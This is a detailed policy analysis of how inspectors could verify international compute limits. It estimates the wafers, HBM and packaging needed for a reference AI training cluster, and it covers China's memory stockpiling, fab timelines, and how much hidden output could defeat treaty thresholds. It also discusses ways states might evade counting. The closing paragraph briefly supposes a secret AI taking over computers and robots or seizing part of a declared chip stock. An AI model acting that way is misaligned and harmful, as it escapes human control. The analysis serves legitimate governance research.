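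Packaging wafers are much easier to make than logic wafers. A basic silicon interposer has wiring but no transistors, so a plant can make it with old equipment. Packaging a B200 is harder. Its two logic dies and eight memory stacks take up so much space that at most about 13 B200s fit on a wafer. But because each B200 does twice the work of an H100, the reference run would still need only about 5,800 to 8,500 packaging wafers.

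### Host processors, switches and ordinary memory

A working cluster also needs host processors, which run each server's operating system and feed data to the accelerators, and switches, which connect the servers to one another. Bernstein estimated that host processors would take about 11% of the logic wafers for a terawatt of computing. If switches need as many wafers as host processors, which is only a guess, the two would add roughly 800 wafers to the 3,100 for H100 logic dies. Those 800 wafers are about 5% of the cluster's logic and memory wafers combined.

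Ordinary server memory is a much bigger addition. A test server in Micron's *Accelerating LLM Inference with HBM3E* has eight H100s and 2 TB of DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM. That is 256 GB per H100, over three times as much as its HBM. HBM takes three to four times as many wafers per gigabyte as standard DRAM, according to *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS. On that basis, the servers' DDR5 would need another 10,000 to 13,000 DRAM wafers, nearly as many as the HBM.

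A secret developer could buy most of these parts on the open market, where they would attract little attention. Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei uses shell companies to have its network switches and data-centre processors made at TSMC, which frees SMIC's scarce wafers for Ascend chips.

### Who uses the world's supply?

Epoch AI estimates that the four designers used about 10% of advanced logic wafers in 2025, but about 90% of the world's HBM by value and 87% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. A shorter Epoch AI analysis gives 12% for logic because it assumes a longer delay between making the die and selling the chip, and so compares the chips with wafer production from an earlier year, when it was lower.

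The reference cluster is a correspondingly larger share of the packaging supply.

| Input | Wafers for the reference cluster | Yearly supply | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3,100–5,000 | 3.4 million (TSMC, 3 nm and 5 nm, 2025) | about 0.1% |
| HBM | 12,300–16,400 | 4.8–6.0 million (late-2026 rate) | 0.2–0.3% |
| Packaging | 5,400–6,300 | 645,000 (TSMC CoWoS, 2025) | 0.8–1.0% |

The HBM supply is the sum of the capacities TrendForce reports: 150,000–200,000 wafers a month each for Samsung and SK hynix, and around 100,000 for Micron by the end of 2026. The total would be smaller for 2025, when Micron's capacity was less than half its 2026 figure.

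The inputs in shortest supply have changed over time. By Epoch AI's estimates, the four designers' share of CoWoS capacity fell from 99% in early 2025 to 84% by the end of the year, as TSMC expanded, while their share of HBM rose from 64–68% through 2024 to 97% in the last quarter of 2025. By May 2026, CNAS considered logic wafers and memory the tightest inputs and quoted SemiAnalysis's description of packaging as "tight but easing".

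### China's memory supply

Export controls have made China a test case for a country that has logic dies but cannot freely buy memory. The United States announced restrictions on HBM on 2 December 2024 and required full compliance by 31 December. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues counted 13 million foreign HBM stacks that China had obtained. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between announcement and enforcement. Each Ascend 910C uses eight stacks, so 13 million would equip 1.6 million of them.

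Epoch AI found signs of the rush in market data. Buyers other than the four American designers took 36% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024, worth about $2.65 billion. Their share fell to 15% the next quarter. Epoch AI values the 7 million stacks at $1.3–1.7 billion, which would explain much of the extra buying in the fourth quarter. Someone monitoring total sales could have detected the stockpiling, but not where the stacks went.

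At Huawei's 80% packaging yield, a reference cluster of 185,000 910Cs would use 1.85 million stacks, so the stockpile could have supplied seven such clusters. SemiAnalysis expected the stockpile to run out around the end of 2025, but its own output estimates imply that Huawei's 2024 and 2025 Ascends would have used only 10 to 11 million stacks, including losses. The remaining 2 to 3 million would be enough for at least one reference cluster, unless other Chinese chip designers had already used them.

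Forecasts of China's own HBM production have varied widely. In August 2025 Patel and colleagues expected ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT), the leading Chinese memory maker, to match Micron's capacity for making the copper-filled holes by the end of that year. Micron then had capacity for 40,000–50,000 HBM wafers a month, enough for about 25 million eight-layer stacks a year at 60% yield. A month later the SemiAnalysis report on Ascend production forecast only 2 million CXMT stacks for 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate was similar in scale, with enough Chinese HBM for 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. The August forecast was for capacity rather than output, and Patel and colleagues thought CXMT would need time to convert its lines and raise its yields.

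By November 2026 even the low forecasts looked optimistic. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) finds that no Chinese maker yet produces HBM in volume. CXMT has begun to make HBM3E, but only in small quantities, according to The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. The 950DT, which was supposed to ship 320,000 units this year, is also late. According to broker research in 中财网's *华为自研HBM突破位宽翻倍 960DT成国产大模型训练新底座* (2026), volume supply will begin at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, and the delay is due to production capacity, not demand.

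Huawei still seems to depend on foreign memory. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) reports, citing anonymous sources, that Huawei has told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, will run largely on Samsung and SK hynix stacks, and has asked some to find the memory themselves. A Shenzhen broker quoted in the paper said that one HBM3E unit cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If that price held, 1.85 million stacks would cost $7.4 billion, which is a lot for a company but affordable for a large state, if it could find that many.

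Huawei's own memory is harder to assess. Downing notes that the company already ships HBM without naming its source. In August 2025, Patel and colleagues identified two affiliates, XMC for the wafers and SJSemi for the packaging, and described their capacity as research scale. Huawei will present a new design at a conference in February 2027. Yicai Global's *Huawei, CXMT Challenge South Korean Rivals in Advanced Memory Chip Research* (2026) describes memory controllers built into the stack and five wafers bonded together before being cut into dies. The design's data connections are twice as dense as those in Samsung's and SK hynix's current products, but TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) cautions that it is unknown how close the design is to commercial production. The broker research treats it as a breakthrough in domestic supply, which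 is premature if the 960DT still needs Korean stacks.

The difference between a shortage for an industry and a shortage for one cluster matters a great deal for a treaty. Two million stacks a year would leave Huawei, which wants to sell over a million accelerators, severely short, but would be just enough for the reference cluster.

China would have enough DRAM wafers to make its own high-bandwidth memory stacks. Two million eight-layer stacks contain 16 million DRAM dies, which take about 44,000 wafers at 60% yield. That is 1.4% of a year's production at the 257,000 wafers a month that Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to run in 2026. Even at 20% yield, the share would be about 4%. CXMT lacks the tooling and skill to turn DRAM wafers into working stacks, but it may acquire both.

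### Is memory the better thing to count?

Memory is a useful unit of account because three companies dominate the supply and nearly all HBM goes into accelerators. Missing HBM therefore has few innocent explanations, whereas missing logic wafers might have become phone chips. Equipment makers' service records could also help inspectors find plants that a state has not declared, because HBM production relies on specialised machines that need the makers' engineers. Patel and colleagues describe how Hanmi, which had supplied all of SK hynix's bonding machines until late 2024, withdrew its service engineers in a dispute in 2025. Without them, SK hynix would have become unable to ship its leading products within months, if not weeks.

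The memory in a cluster also varies less between chip generations than the number of chips does.

| Chip | Chips for the reference run | HBM per chip | Total HBM (million GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 464,000 | 80 GB | 37 |
| H100 | 146,000 | 80 GB | 12 |
| B200 | 72,000 | 192 GB | 14 |
| Rubin | 29,000 | 288 GB | 8 |
| Ascend 910C | 185,000 | 128 GB | 24 |

From the A100 to Rubin, the number of chips in the cluster falls 16-fold and its total memory about 4.4-fold. But these are commercial chips, and their makers had no reason to use less HBM to avoid inspectors. Training a GPT-4-sized model takes up 10.8 terabytes of memory, and the H100 cluster has over a thousand times that. A state could give each chip two or three stacks of HBM instead of five and split the model among more chips. Each chip would then have less memory bandwidth as well as less capacity, so utilisation would fall,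 especially in reinforcement learning.

Software can save memory too. Patel and colleagues list several methods that developers used when memory was scarce and relied on less when chips had more of it. Developers can recompute intermediate results instead of storing them, move some training data structures out of HBM, or store the model's numbers with fewer bits. Each method reduces speed or accuracy somewhat, but none needs special hardware.

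Chipmakers can also avoid the count by using slower memory, such as the types in graphics cards and phones. Huawei's 950PR has no HBM, and 中财网 reports that it is in volume production. A register of HBM alone would miss these chips, though they add less training capacity than the same number of chips with HBM. Adding the slower types to the register would bring in vast numbers of phones and graphics cards, which would remove most of the advantage of counting memory.

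Stockpiling may be the most serious problem. Given one month's notice of an export rule, China bought 7 million stacks, nearly enough for four reference clusters. A treaty would take far longer to negotiate. Unless the parties declared their existing stacks and let inspectors check them, a memory count would miss a large number from the start. The count would also have to include stacks already mounted in packages, because the American controls left a gap by treating these differently from loose stacks.

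Memory records are therefore more useful as a check on logic records than as a replacement for them. An H100 needs one logic die, five memory stacks and one place on an interposer. If a producer has far more stacks than its declared accelerators need, inspectors can ask about the excess, even if the logic records show no discrepancy.

Inspectors should keep a ledger of packaging as well. The reference cluster would use nearly 1% of TSMC's annual CoWoS packaging capacity but about 0.1% of its annual advanced logic wafers, so diverting enough chips for the cluster would be roughly ten times as noticeable in packaging as in logic. This helps only if inspectors can see the packaging line. A state with a stock of logic dies and memory could package them at home on older equipment, as China already does with Huawei's dies.

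## How many months of fab output is that?

A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month could start the 3,100 logic wafers for the reference cluster in under five days, but the cluster would not be ready to train a model for about eight months. The first figure, called months of starts (wafers divided by wspm), measures how much of the fab's capacity the chips use. The second, elapsed time, also includes cycle time, testing, packaging and installation. Negotiators need both figures, because other states would have most of a year to notice a project that uses only a few days of a large fab's starts.

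The table gives months of starts for three versions of the cluster, assuming that the fab makes nothing else.

| Wafers | What they make | 1,000 wspm | 5,000 wspm | 20,000 wspm | 45,000 wspm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,100 | H100s at 80% die yield | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.16 (under 5 days) | 0.07 (2 days) |
| 20,000 | Ascend 910Cs at 30% die yield | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0.44 (14 days) |
| 25,000 | V100s from a mature 12 nm line | 25 | 5 | 1.25 | 0.56 (17 days) |

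The 1,000 wspm column could describe a small pilot line or a 20,000 wspm fab that uses 5% of its wafer starts for these chips.

### How long until the cluster exists?

Most of the wait is in the fab, where engineers measure cycle time in days per mask layer. A layer is all the processing that goes with one photomask. An average fab takes 1 to 1.5 days per layer and the best take 0.8, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Battling Fab Cycle Times*.

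| Process | Mask layers | Cycle time, average fab | Cycle time, best fabs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 nm | 40–50 | 40–75 days | 32–40 days |
| 14 nm and 10 nm | 60 | 60–90 days | 48 days |
| 7 nm | 80–85 | 80–128 days | 64–68 days |
| 5 nm | 81 | 81–122 days | 65 days |

All the layer counts except the last come from the same article, which describes 7 nm as a future process and includes a guess that 5 nm could need 100 layers. SemiAnalysis' *Embracing Chaos* puts a modern TSMC 5 nm design at about 81 masks, probably fewer than that guess because extreme-ultraviolet machines need fewer exposures. The H100's process belongs to the 5 nm family, so its wafers would normally spend 12 to 17 weeks in the fab, with 100 days as a middle value.

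Wafers spend most of that time waiting for machines, as EmbeddedRelated explains. As a rule of thumb, a wafer takes 2.5 to 3.5 times as long as it would in an empty fab. Fab owners accept the queues because idle machines are expensive. A state that cared more about speed than cost could run its line well below capacity and get its wafers weeks sooner.

SMIC's wafers probably take longer to make than TSMC's. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, examined cross-sections of a phone chip made with SMIC's newest process. They found that the process matches the density of TSMC's N6 only by forming far more of its fine patterns in several rounds. For example, they infer that SMIC prints lines 128 nm apart and then uses them to form a grid four times finer. That takes one mask but several extra steps, so counting masks may understate the time. The slow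 end of the 7 nm range, about 130 days, is a reasonable guess for SMIC.

Finished wafers still have to be made into accelerators. Epoch AI allows one to four weeks for testing and cutting up the wafers, then about eight weeks (range six to ten) for packaging, final assembly and final tests. Installation time depends on whether the building, power and network are ready. The next table assumes it takes two months, which is a guess.

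| Cluster and fab | Cycle time | Starts | Testing and packaging | Installation | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100s, 20,000 wspm | 3.3 | 0.2 | 2.4 | 2 | 7.9 |
| H100s, 1,000 wspm | 3.3 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 2 | 10.8 |
| 910Cs, 20,000 wspm | 4.3 | 1 | 2.4 | 2 | 9.7 |
| 910Cs, 5,000 wspm | 4.3 | 4 | 2.4 | 2 | 12.7 |
| 910Cs, 1,000 wspm | 4.3 | 20 | 2.4 | 2 | 28.7 |

A fab 20 times larger finishes the H100 cluster only three months sooner, because most steps take the same time however many wafers go through. The training run adds 100 days.

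For the H100, the middle estimate from wafer start to finished chip is about 25 weeks, with 16 weeks using the fastest values and 31 using the slowest. The trade association ECIA gives a similar range for semiconductors in general, from an average of 12 weeks to more than six months. ALKU's *10 Semiconductor Manufacturing Process Steps to Enhance Business Efficiency*, a company blog and so a weaker source, gives up to 26 weeks.

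These totals assume that memory and packaging capacity are available. Epoch AI allows five months from the start of a memory wafer to the finished accelerator, so memory would not delay the cluster if the memory maker had enough capacity and started when the fab did. Packaging could be slower, since a line that handled 1,000 packaging wafers a month would need about six months for the H100 cluster.

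A new fab would take even longer because it cannot run at full rate from the start. Machines arrive over many months, and one missing type can hold up all the others. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told investors that some equipment it had already bought might not form production lines in 2026 because it lacked supporting tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*. Engineers also have to find the causes of defects, and an attempted fix can take a full cycle time to show up in finished wafers. Even TSMC needs about a year of production to bring a standard fab phase to its full 25,000 wafers a month, according to an expert interview behind Global Semi Research's *Decoding TSMC's Advanced Process Roadmap* (2026). SemiWiki expects TSMC's Fab 20 to produce only 20,000–25,000 wafers a month in its early stages at 2 nm. If a hidden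 line climbed steadily to 1,000 wspm over a year, it would need 8.6 months to start 3,100 wafers, compared with 3.1 months at full rate.

A state with a slow fab could, however, start training before it had the whole cluster. At 1,000 wspm and SMIC's yields, about 9,200 Ascend 910Cs would arrive each month. If each chip were used on arrival and utilisation stayed at 40%, the reference run would finish about 350 days after the first delivery, with only 106,000 chips installed. Waiting for all 185,000 would take 20 months, plus 100 days for the run. In practice the developer would have to pause occasionally to spread the run over more chips, and would lose some of the time saved. Still, for a slow fab, the months of production needed for the full cluster overstate the delay before a model is finished.

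Long cycle times give inspectors more time to find wafers. With a 100-day cycle, each wafer stays in the fab for more than three months, so inspectors who counted every wafer there once a quarter would have a chance to find all 3,100 for the reference cluster. If the fab rushed some wafers through in 65 days, inspectors would have to come every two months. A fab that starts 20,000 wafers a month with a 100-day cycle holds about 66,000 at once (monthly starts multiplied by cycle time in months), so the cluster's wafers would be about 5% of those inspectors had to count.

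### How much can real fabs start?

Leading-edge fabs tend to be built in phases of 20,000 to 30,000 wafer starts per month. TSMC's standard phase is 25,000, and its plan for Arizona combined 20,000 at 5 nm with 30,000 at 3 nm, according to SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm Fab Costs*. A site can have several phases. Global Semi Research puts the full capacity of the eight phases of Fab 18B in southern Taiwan at 200,000 wafers a month. At that rate, the site could start 3,100 wafers in about eleven hours.

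Estimates for TSMC's 3 nm process agree fairly well. TrendForce's *TSMC 3nm Monthly Wafer Starts to Hit 180K by Early 4Q26* (2026) gives nearly 150,000 wspm for the first half of 2026 and forecasts 180,000 by early in the fourth quarter. TechNode's *TSMC 3nm capacity still tight, prices seen rising 15% in second half* (2026) gives 160,000–175,000 for the second quarter. Both reports rely on unnamed industry sources. Epoch AI's revenue-based estimate for the last quarter of 2025 is lower, at 133,000 finished wafers a month, although Global Semi Research put capacity above 150,000 by the end of that year. Cycle time explains part of the gap, since many of the wafers TSMC shipped in the fourth quarter had entered the fab in the third, when TSMC had less equipment.

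At 5 nm, Epoch AI's figures imply 192,000 wafers a month in the same quarter. TrendForce reports that TSMC is converting some of its 5 nm equipment to 3 nm, so that number may fall.

Estimates for China differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 45,000 wafer starts per month at the end of 2025, with 60,000 forecast for 2026 and 80,000 for 2027, and they call this conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) relays a Nikkei report that the whole country made fewer than 20,000 such wafers a month in early 2026 and aimed for 100,000 within one to two years.

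Tom's Hardware also quotes a note from the bank UBS, which gives 30,000–50,000 for 2025 and 50,000–60,000 or more for 2026. Tom's Hardware takes the 2025 figure to cover everything from 28 nm down. If so, SMIC's 7 nm capacity must be well below that figure. But the note could also be referring to the capacity that China adds each year.

| Producer | Wafers a month | Wafers for the reference cluster | Share of a year's output |
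|---|---|---|---|
| One large leading-edge fab | 20,000 | 3,100–5,000 (H100) | 1.3–2.1% |
| TSMC at 5 nm, 2025 average | 181,000 | 3,100–5,000 (H100) | 0.14–0.23% |
| TSMC at 3 nm and 5 nm, 2025 average | 287,000 | 3,100–5,000 (H100) | 0.09–0.15% |
| TSMC at 3 nm, late 2026 | 180,000 | 4,500 (Rubin) | 0.2% |
| SMIC, end of 2025 (Patel and colleagues) | 45,000 | 20,000 (910C) | 3.7% |
| SMIC, 2026 forecast (Patel and colleagues) | 60,000 | 20,000 (910C) | 2.8% |
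| All of China, early 2026 (Nikkei) | under 20,000 | 20,000 (910C) | over 8% |

Idle machines are unlikely to explain the disagreement about China. TrendForce reports that SMIC used 93.7% of its total capacity in the second quarter of 2026 and plans to stay near 95%, keeping the rest for research and development. If SMIC also reserves about 5% of its advanced lines, and those lines start 45,000 wafers a month, that reserved capacity could produce enough wafers for the reference cluster in about nine months.

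A more likely cause is that analysts count different things. OECD's *The chip landscape* warns that a leading commercial database lists only one process per fab, often the most advanced, so adding up the entries tends to overstate capacity at the smallest nodes. The OECD also thinks it probably underestimates China's total capacity, because Chinese firms have little incentive to disclose theirs.

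Huawei's needs offer a rough check on estimates of SMIC's output. If SMIC supplies the dies for the Ascends that Epoch AI expects in 2026, it will need 41,000 to 88,000 wafers, depending on how many of the 910Cs use leftover TSMC dies. Huawei also sells tens of millions of phones a year. If 40 million of them use a 137 mm² processor with a 70% yield, they add about 130,000 wafers, for a total of 14,000 to 18,000 a month. Output at Nikkei's figure would just cover this, with little left for other designers such as Cambricon. At 45,000 wspm, more than half of SMIC's advanced capacity would be left for them. That is hard to reconcile with a Huawei executive's complaint that China's advanced fabs cannot meet demand for phone and AI chips at once. The number of phones is a guess, but the check suggests that SMIC's real output is nearer the low estimate.

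The forecast of 60,000 for 2026 also looks optimistic. Zhao expected SMIC to add about 40,000 wafers of monthly capacity that year across all its processes, so the forecast holds only if more than a third of the new capacity is at 7 nm or below. According to Tom's Hardware, the expansion may go mostly to older processes. SMIC already has a lot of capacity on those processes. AnySilicon reports a total capacity of 1.097 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the second quarter, or roughly 490,000 wafers at 300 mm.

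SMIC may no longer be the only Chinese producer at 7 nm. heise cites a Reuters report that Hua Hong has begun 7 nm production with Huawei's involvement, and Patel and colleagues describe other fabs that they believe Huawei owns. Inspectors who watched only SMIC could miss a growing part of China's output.

### How small could a steady supply be?

A state that is willing to wait can build a large stock of chips from very few wafers a month. If it makes r chips a year and a fraction f of its stock fails each year, then T years after the first wafer start it has

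N = (r / f) × (1 − e^(−f(T − L)))

L, the delay between starting a wafer and having a finished chip, is about half a year. The table assumes that 5% of chips fail beyond repair each year. It uses 35 H100s per wafer (60% die yield) for a producer like TSMC, and 7.3 H100e per wafer for one making 910Cs at SMIC's 30% yield.

| Stock | Time from first wafer start | H100e per month | H100 wafers per month | 910C wafers per month |
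|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | 1 year | 16,900 | 480 | 2,300 |
| 100,000 H100e | 2 years | 5,800 | 165 | 790 |
| 100,000 H100e | 5 years | 2,100 | 59 | 280 |
| 1 million H100e | 1 year | 169,000 | 4,800 | 23,000 |
| 1 million H100e | 2 years | 58,000 | 1,650 | 7,900 |
| 1 million H100e | 5 years | 21,000 | 590 | 2,800 |

On the reference assumptions, 100,000 H100e could finish the reference run in 146 days and a million could finish it in 15.

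The deadline matters much more than the failure rate. Extending it from one year to five cuts the monthly output needed by a factor of eight, partly because no chips come out in the first six months. If 20% of chips failed each year instead of 5%, the figures in the five-year rows would rise by about a third and those in the one-year rows by only 4%. A state that diverted finished accelerators from an existing line would avoid this wait and could reach the one-year targets with half the monthly output.

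At the slowest rate in the table, a producer with TSMC's yields needs only two wafers a day, or 0.3% of the starts at a fab of 20,000 wspm. A separate hidden fab would need a much larger capacity because it must have at least one of every type of machine. One fast exposure machine can process more than 250 wafers an hour, which in theory could support about 2,200 wspm even if each wafer needed 81 passes. Real fabs need several types of exposure machine and have to stop them for maintenance, but the smallest workable line could probably make 100,000 H100e within two years, even at SMIC's yields.

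A producer limited to SMIC's technology would need 23,000 wafers a month to make a million H100e in one year. That is about half of SMIC's advanced capacity by Patel and colleagues' estimate, and more than China's entire advanced output by Nikkei's. By Epoch AI's estimates of 2026 production, a million H100e is nearly 14 months of Huawei's output and 16 days of Nvidia's.

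## How much undeclared output would defeat a compute limit?

The undeclared output needed to defeat a compute limit ranges from less than one wafer to more than 30,000, depending on what negotiators want the limit to prevent. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar question about plutonium and uranium. They set an amount of missing material that they must detect and a deadline for detecting it.

### The nuclear precedent

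The IAEA calls this amount a significant quantity. It is roughly what a state would need to make one bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The agency sets it at 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, and pairs each amount with a timeliness goal. Inspectors should detect a diversion within one month if the material could go almost directly into a weapon, three months if it is still inside spent fuel, and a year if a state would first have to enrich it.

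The amounts go back to a 1967 United Nations expert report, and critics have long thought them too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kg of plutonium. In 1995 Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, of the US Natural Resources Defense Council, argued that a skilled designer could make a small bomb with about 1 kg, and that the agency should cut its figure to match. The deadlines may also be too long. The agency estimates that a state could turn plutonium metal into weapon parts in 7 to 10 days, so inspectors could meet the one-month goal and still be too late.

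A significant quantity is useful only for checking declared accounts. As Baker describes the system, states declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and inspectors compare those accounts with their own measurements. To find secret plants, the agency relies on its own limited information and tips from national intelligence services. A significant quantity of wafers would likewise set a standard for auditing declared fabs, but inspectors could not apply it to fabs they do not know about.

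An equivalent for chips would have to be based on computing power, because wafers differ so much in what they yield. A wafer gives 47 H100s if 80% of dies and 97% of packages work. A SMIC wafer of Ascend 910Cs gives the equivalent of 7.3 H100s if 30% of dies work. A single limit in wafers would be about six times stricter for SMIC than for the H100's producer. The treaty would also have to specify an arithmetic precision and a period over which losses are added up. A fab that lost 260 wafers a month would never lose many at once, but within a year it would have lost enough for the reference cluster.

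The deadline could follow from the production times in the previous section.

| What the state diverts | Months until the cluster works | Months until the reference run ends |
|---|---|---|
| Finished accelerators | 2 | 5.3 |
| Finished wafers | 4.4 | 7.7 |
| Starts at a working 20,000 wspm fab | 7.9 | 11.2 |

The draft treaty from Scher and colleagues would require states to update their registers of chip clusters at least every 90 days. That would give inspectors a chance to notice missing accelerators before the run ended, a better margin than they have with plutonium metal. But they would have that margin only for a run this large. The draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, which the reference cluster would pass within five hours of starting.

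### Treaty limits in wafers

The next table converts five amounts of hidden computing power into wafers. Forecasters have considered the two largest as possible sizes for a secret Chinese project in *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development.

| Hidden computing power | Where the figure comes from | Leading-edge wafers | 7 nm wafers |
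|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | registration limit in the draft from Scher and colleagues | 0.34 | 2.2 |
| 10,000 H100e | size below which satellites may miss a data centre | 215 | 1,400 |
| 100,000 H100e | about two-thirds of the reference cluster | 2,150 | 13,700 |
| 500,000 H100e | secret project in one branch of *AI 2040* | 10,700 | 68,000 |
| 1.5 million H100e | median estimate for a secret project in *AI 2040* | 32,000 | 205,000 |

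The leading-edge column assumes an 80% die yield. If the yield is 60%, every count in that column rises by a third. The 7 nm column assumes 910Cs made at SMIC's 30% yield. If a 910C performs only 60% as well as an H100, as McGuire cites, the 7 nm counts also rise by about a third.

The 10,000 H100e row marks the size below which outsiders may not recognise a data centre. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a data centre of that size needs large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building of about 2,000 m². At 1,000 H100e, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and at 100 the whole facility fits in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out a secret facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e if the owner works to hide it, so the chips from 215 to 2,150 wafers could perhaps sit in one building without anyone noticing.

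Scher and colleagues based the 16 H100e limit on how long an unregistered cluster would take to break their training limits, not on wafer counts. At 50% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP, above which a run needs approval, and two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, above which runs are banned. On this section's more cautious assumptions (16-bit arithmetic and 40% utilisation), they would take 18 days and five years. The reference run would take them 2,500 years.

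Cost and detectability also influenced the choice. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would cross the line by accident. According to the website If Anyone Builds It, which carries a version of the same draft, clusters of 100,000 chips are easy to find and clusters of 10,000 probably are too. Whether clusters of 1,000 can be found easily is uncertain, and finding those below 100 may be quite difficult. The site suggests a treaty could register the largest clusters first, allowing 10 days for those above 100,000 H100e and another 30 days for those above 10,000.

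The limit also covers memory, which makes it tighter for some chips. A cluster must be registered if it has more than 1,280 GB of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Ten 910Cs have exactly that much memory but only about half the computing power of 16 H100s. A SMIC wafer yields about nine 910Cs, so the limit for these chips is roughly one wafer, not the 2.2 in the table.

The training limits are judgement calls. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP because they expect models below that level to be safe with current algorithms and want a buffer in case algorithms improve. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about three times that much compute. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of existing models. By mid-2025, 50 to 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many of them have published weights, so a treaty cannot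 stop people from using them, but it could stop large modifications. Models trained with 10^22 FLOP have so far seemed harmless.

Other proposals are more permissive. Koopmanschap and Barten list one by Al Ramiah and colleagues that sets a ban at 10^25 FLOP. They also list *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*, which both set a ban at 10^27 FLOP and cap a cluster's speed. The table shows the fewest H100s that could break each limit, allowing 100 days for limits on total FLOP and counting peak 16-bit speed for limits on cluster speed.

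| Limit | Proposal | H100s | Leading-edge wafers | 7 nm wafers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | Scher and colleagues | 290 | 6 | 40 |
| 10^25 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues | 2,900 | 63 | 400 |
| 10^27 FLOP | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | 293,000 | 6,300 | 40,000 |
| 10^19 FLOP/s | Miotti and colleagues | 10,100 | 217 | 1,400 |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | Aguirre | 101,000 | 2,170 | 13,900 |

The speed cap in *A Narrow Path* is much tighter than its other limit. A cluster running at that cap would need about eight years to do 10^27 FLOP.

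Inspectors have no realistic chance of detecting six undeclared wafers at a fab that starts 240,000 a year. But a treaty's significant quantity, the amount inspectors must not miss, can be larger than its legal limit. Nuclear treaties do not let a state divert even a gram of plutonium, yet the IAEA designs its inspections to detect the diversion of 8 kg. Scher and colleagues deliberately set their ban below the level they consider dangerous, so a state could break it with six wafers' worth of chips without necessarily being a threat. The significant quantity should be based on an estimate of how much compute is dangerous. If the danger starts at training runs the size of today's largest, the significant quantity is about 3,100 wafers.

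### Enough to train a model, or enough to compete?

The threshold for hidden computing power can be absolute, meaning enough to train a dangerous model regardless of what anyone else has, or relative, meaning enough to be significant compared with the computing power of declared projects. Scher and colleagues take the absolute view, writing that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". They are responding to the argument that existing chips can be ignored because new production will soon far exceed them.

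*AI 2040* recommends a policy called Plan A, which depends on the relative view. The two governments keep building chips but put them in data centres that both can inspect, and they try to slow research on algorithms. A secret project can learn many of the algorithms that others discover, but it cannot easily get more chips, so the declared projects pull further ahead as they grow.

A supplement to the scenario estimates that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence, assuming the US government carried out the plan competently. One branch of the scenario assumes a world total of roughly 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. On that total, the range is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100e, or 4,300 to 60,000 leading-edge wafers. The same branch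 assumes a hidden project of about 500,000 H100e, which is smaller than the supplement's median estimate of 1.5 million.

These figures cover only chips that China diverts before the deal begins. They do not include later output from a hidden fab or account for the chance that someone discovers the project afterwards. They also assume good American policy, which is a large assumption.

Commentators round the hidden share differently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) says the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising a podcast about the plan, put about 99% of AI computing power in large data centres that states could declare. In a world with 200 million H100e, that half-point difference is a million H100e, or almost seven reference clusters. These percentages are precise enough for a relative threshold but far too coarse for an absolute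 one.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves itself. That estimate is highly sensitive to how strongly research progress depends on computing power. Suppose the declared projects could get there in a year if unrestricted, using 100 million H100e for research, and the secret project has 500,000. The secret project would need 200 years if progress were proportional to computing power, but 14 if progress rose only with its square root. If it could also use the declared projects' published discoveries, it would need less time still. This calculation is simplified, but it shows that the reliability of a relative threshold depends on the model of AI research behind it.

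The two views conflict most if a treaty shrinks the declared stock. In the online discussion of the scenario, a reader asked the AI Futures Project why the two governments would not destroy the fabs, the most advanced lithography machines and many of the chips. The reader thought that if the deal then collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train advanced models again. The AI Futures Project replied that a secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage under Plan A, but might gain a lot in a world that had given up its chips. In that world, the secret project might by 2040 have made its algorithms 10 or 100 times more efficient and be a few years from automating AI research, with no larger projects to compete against.

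The reader disagreed, arguing that governments that had just blown up their own lithography machines would enforce the limit seriously, and that spies would be more than 70% likely to find the project. The reader also argued that a secret AI would have few computers or robots to take over, whereas under Plan A it could try to seize some of a vast declared stock.

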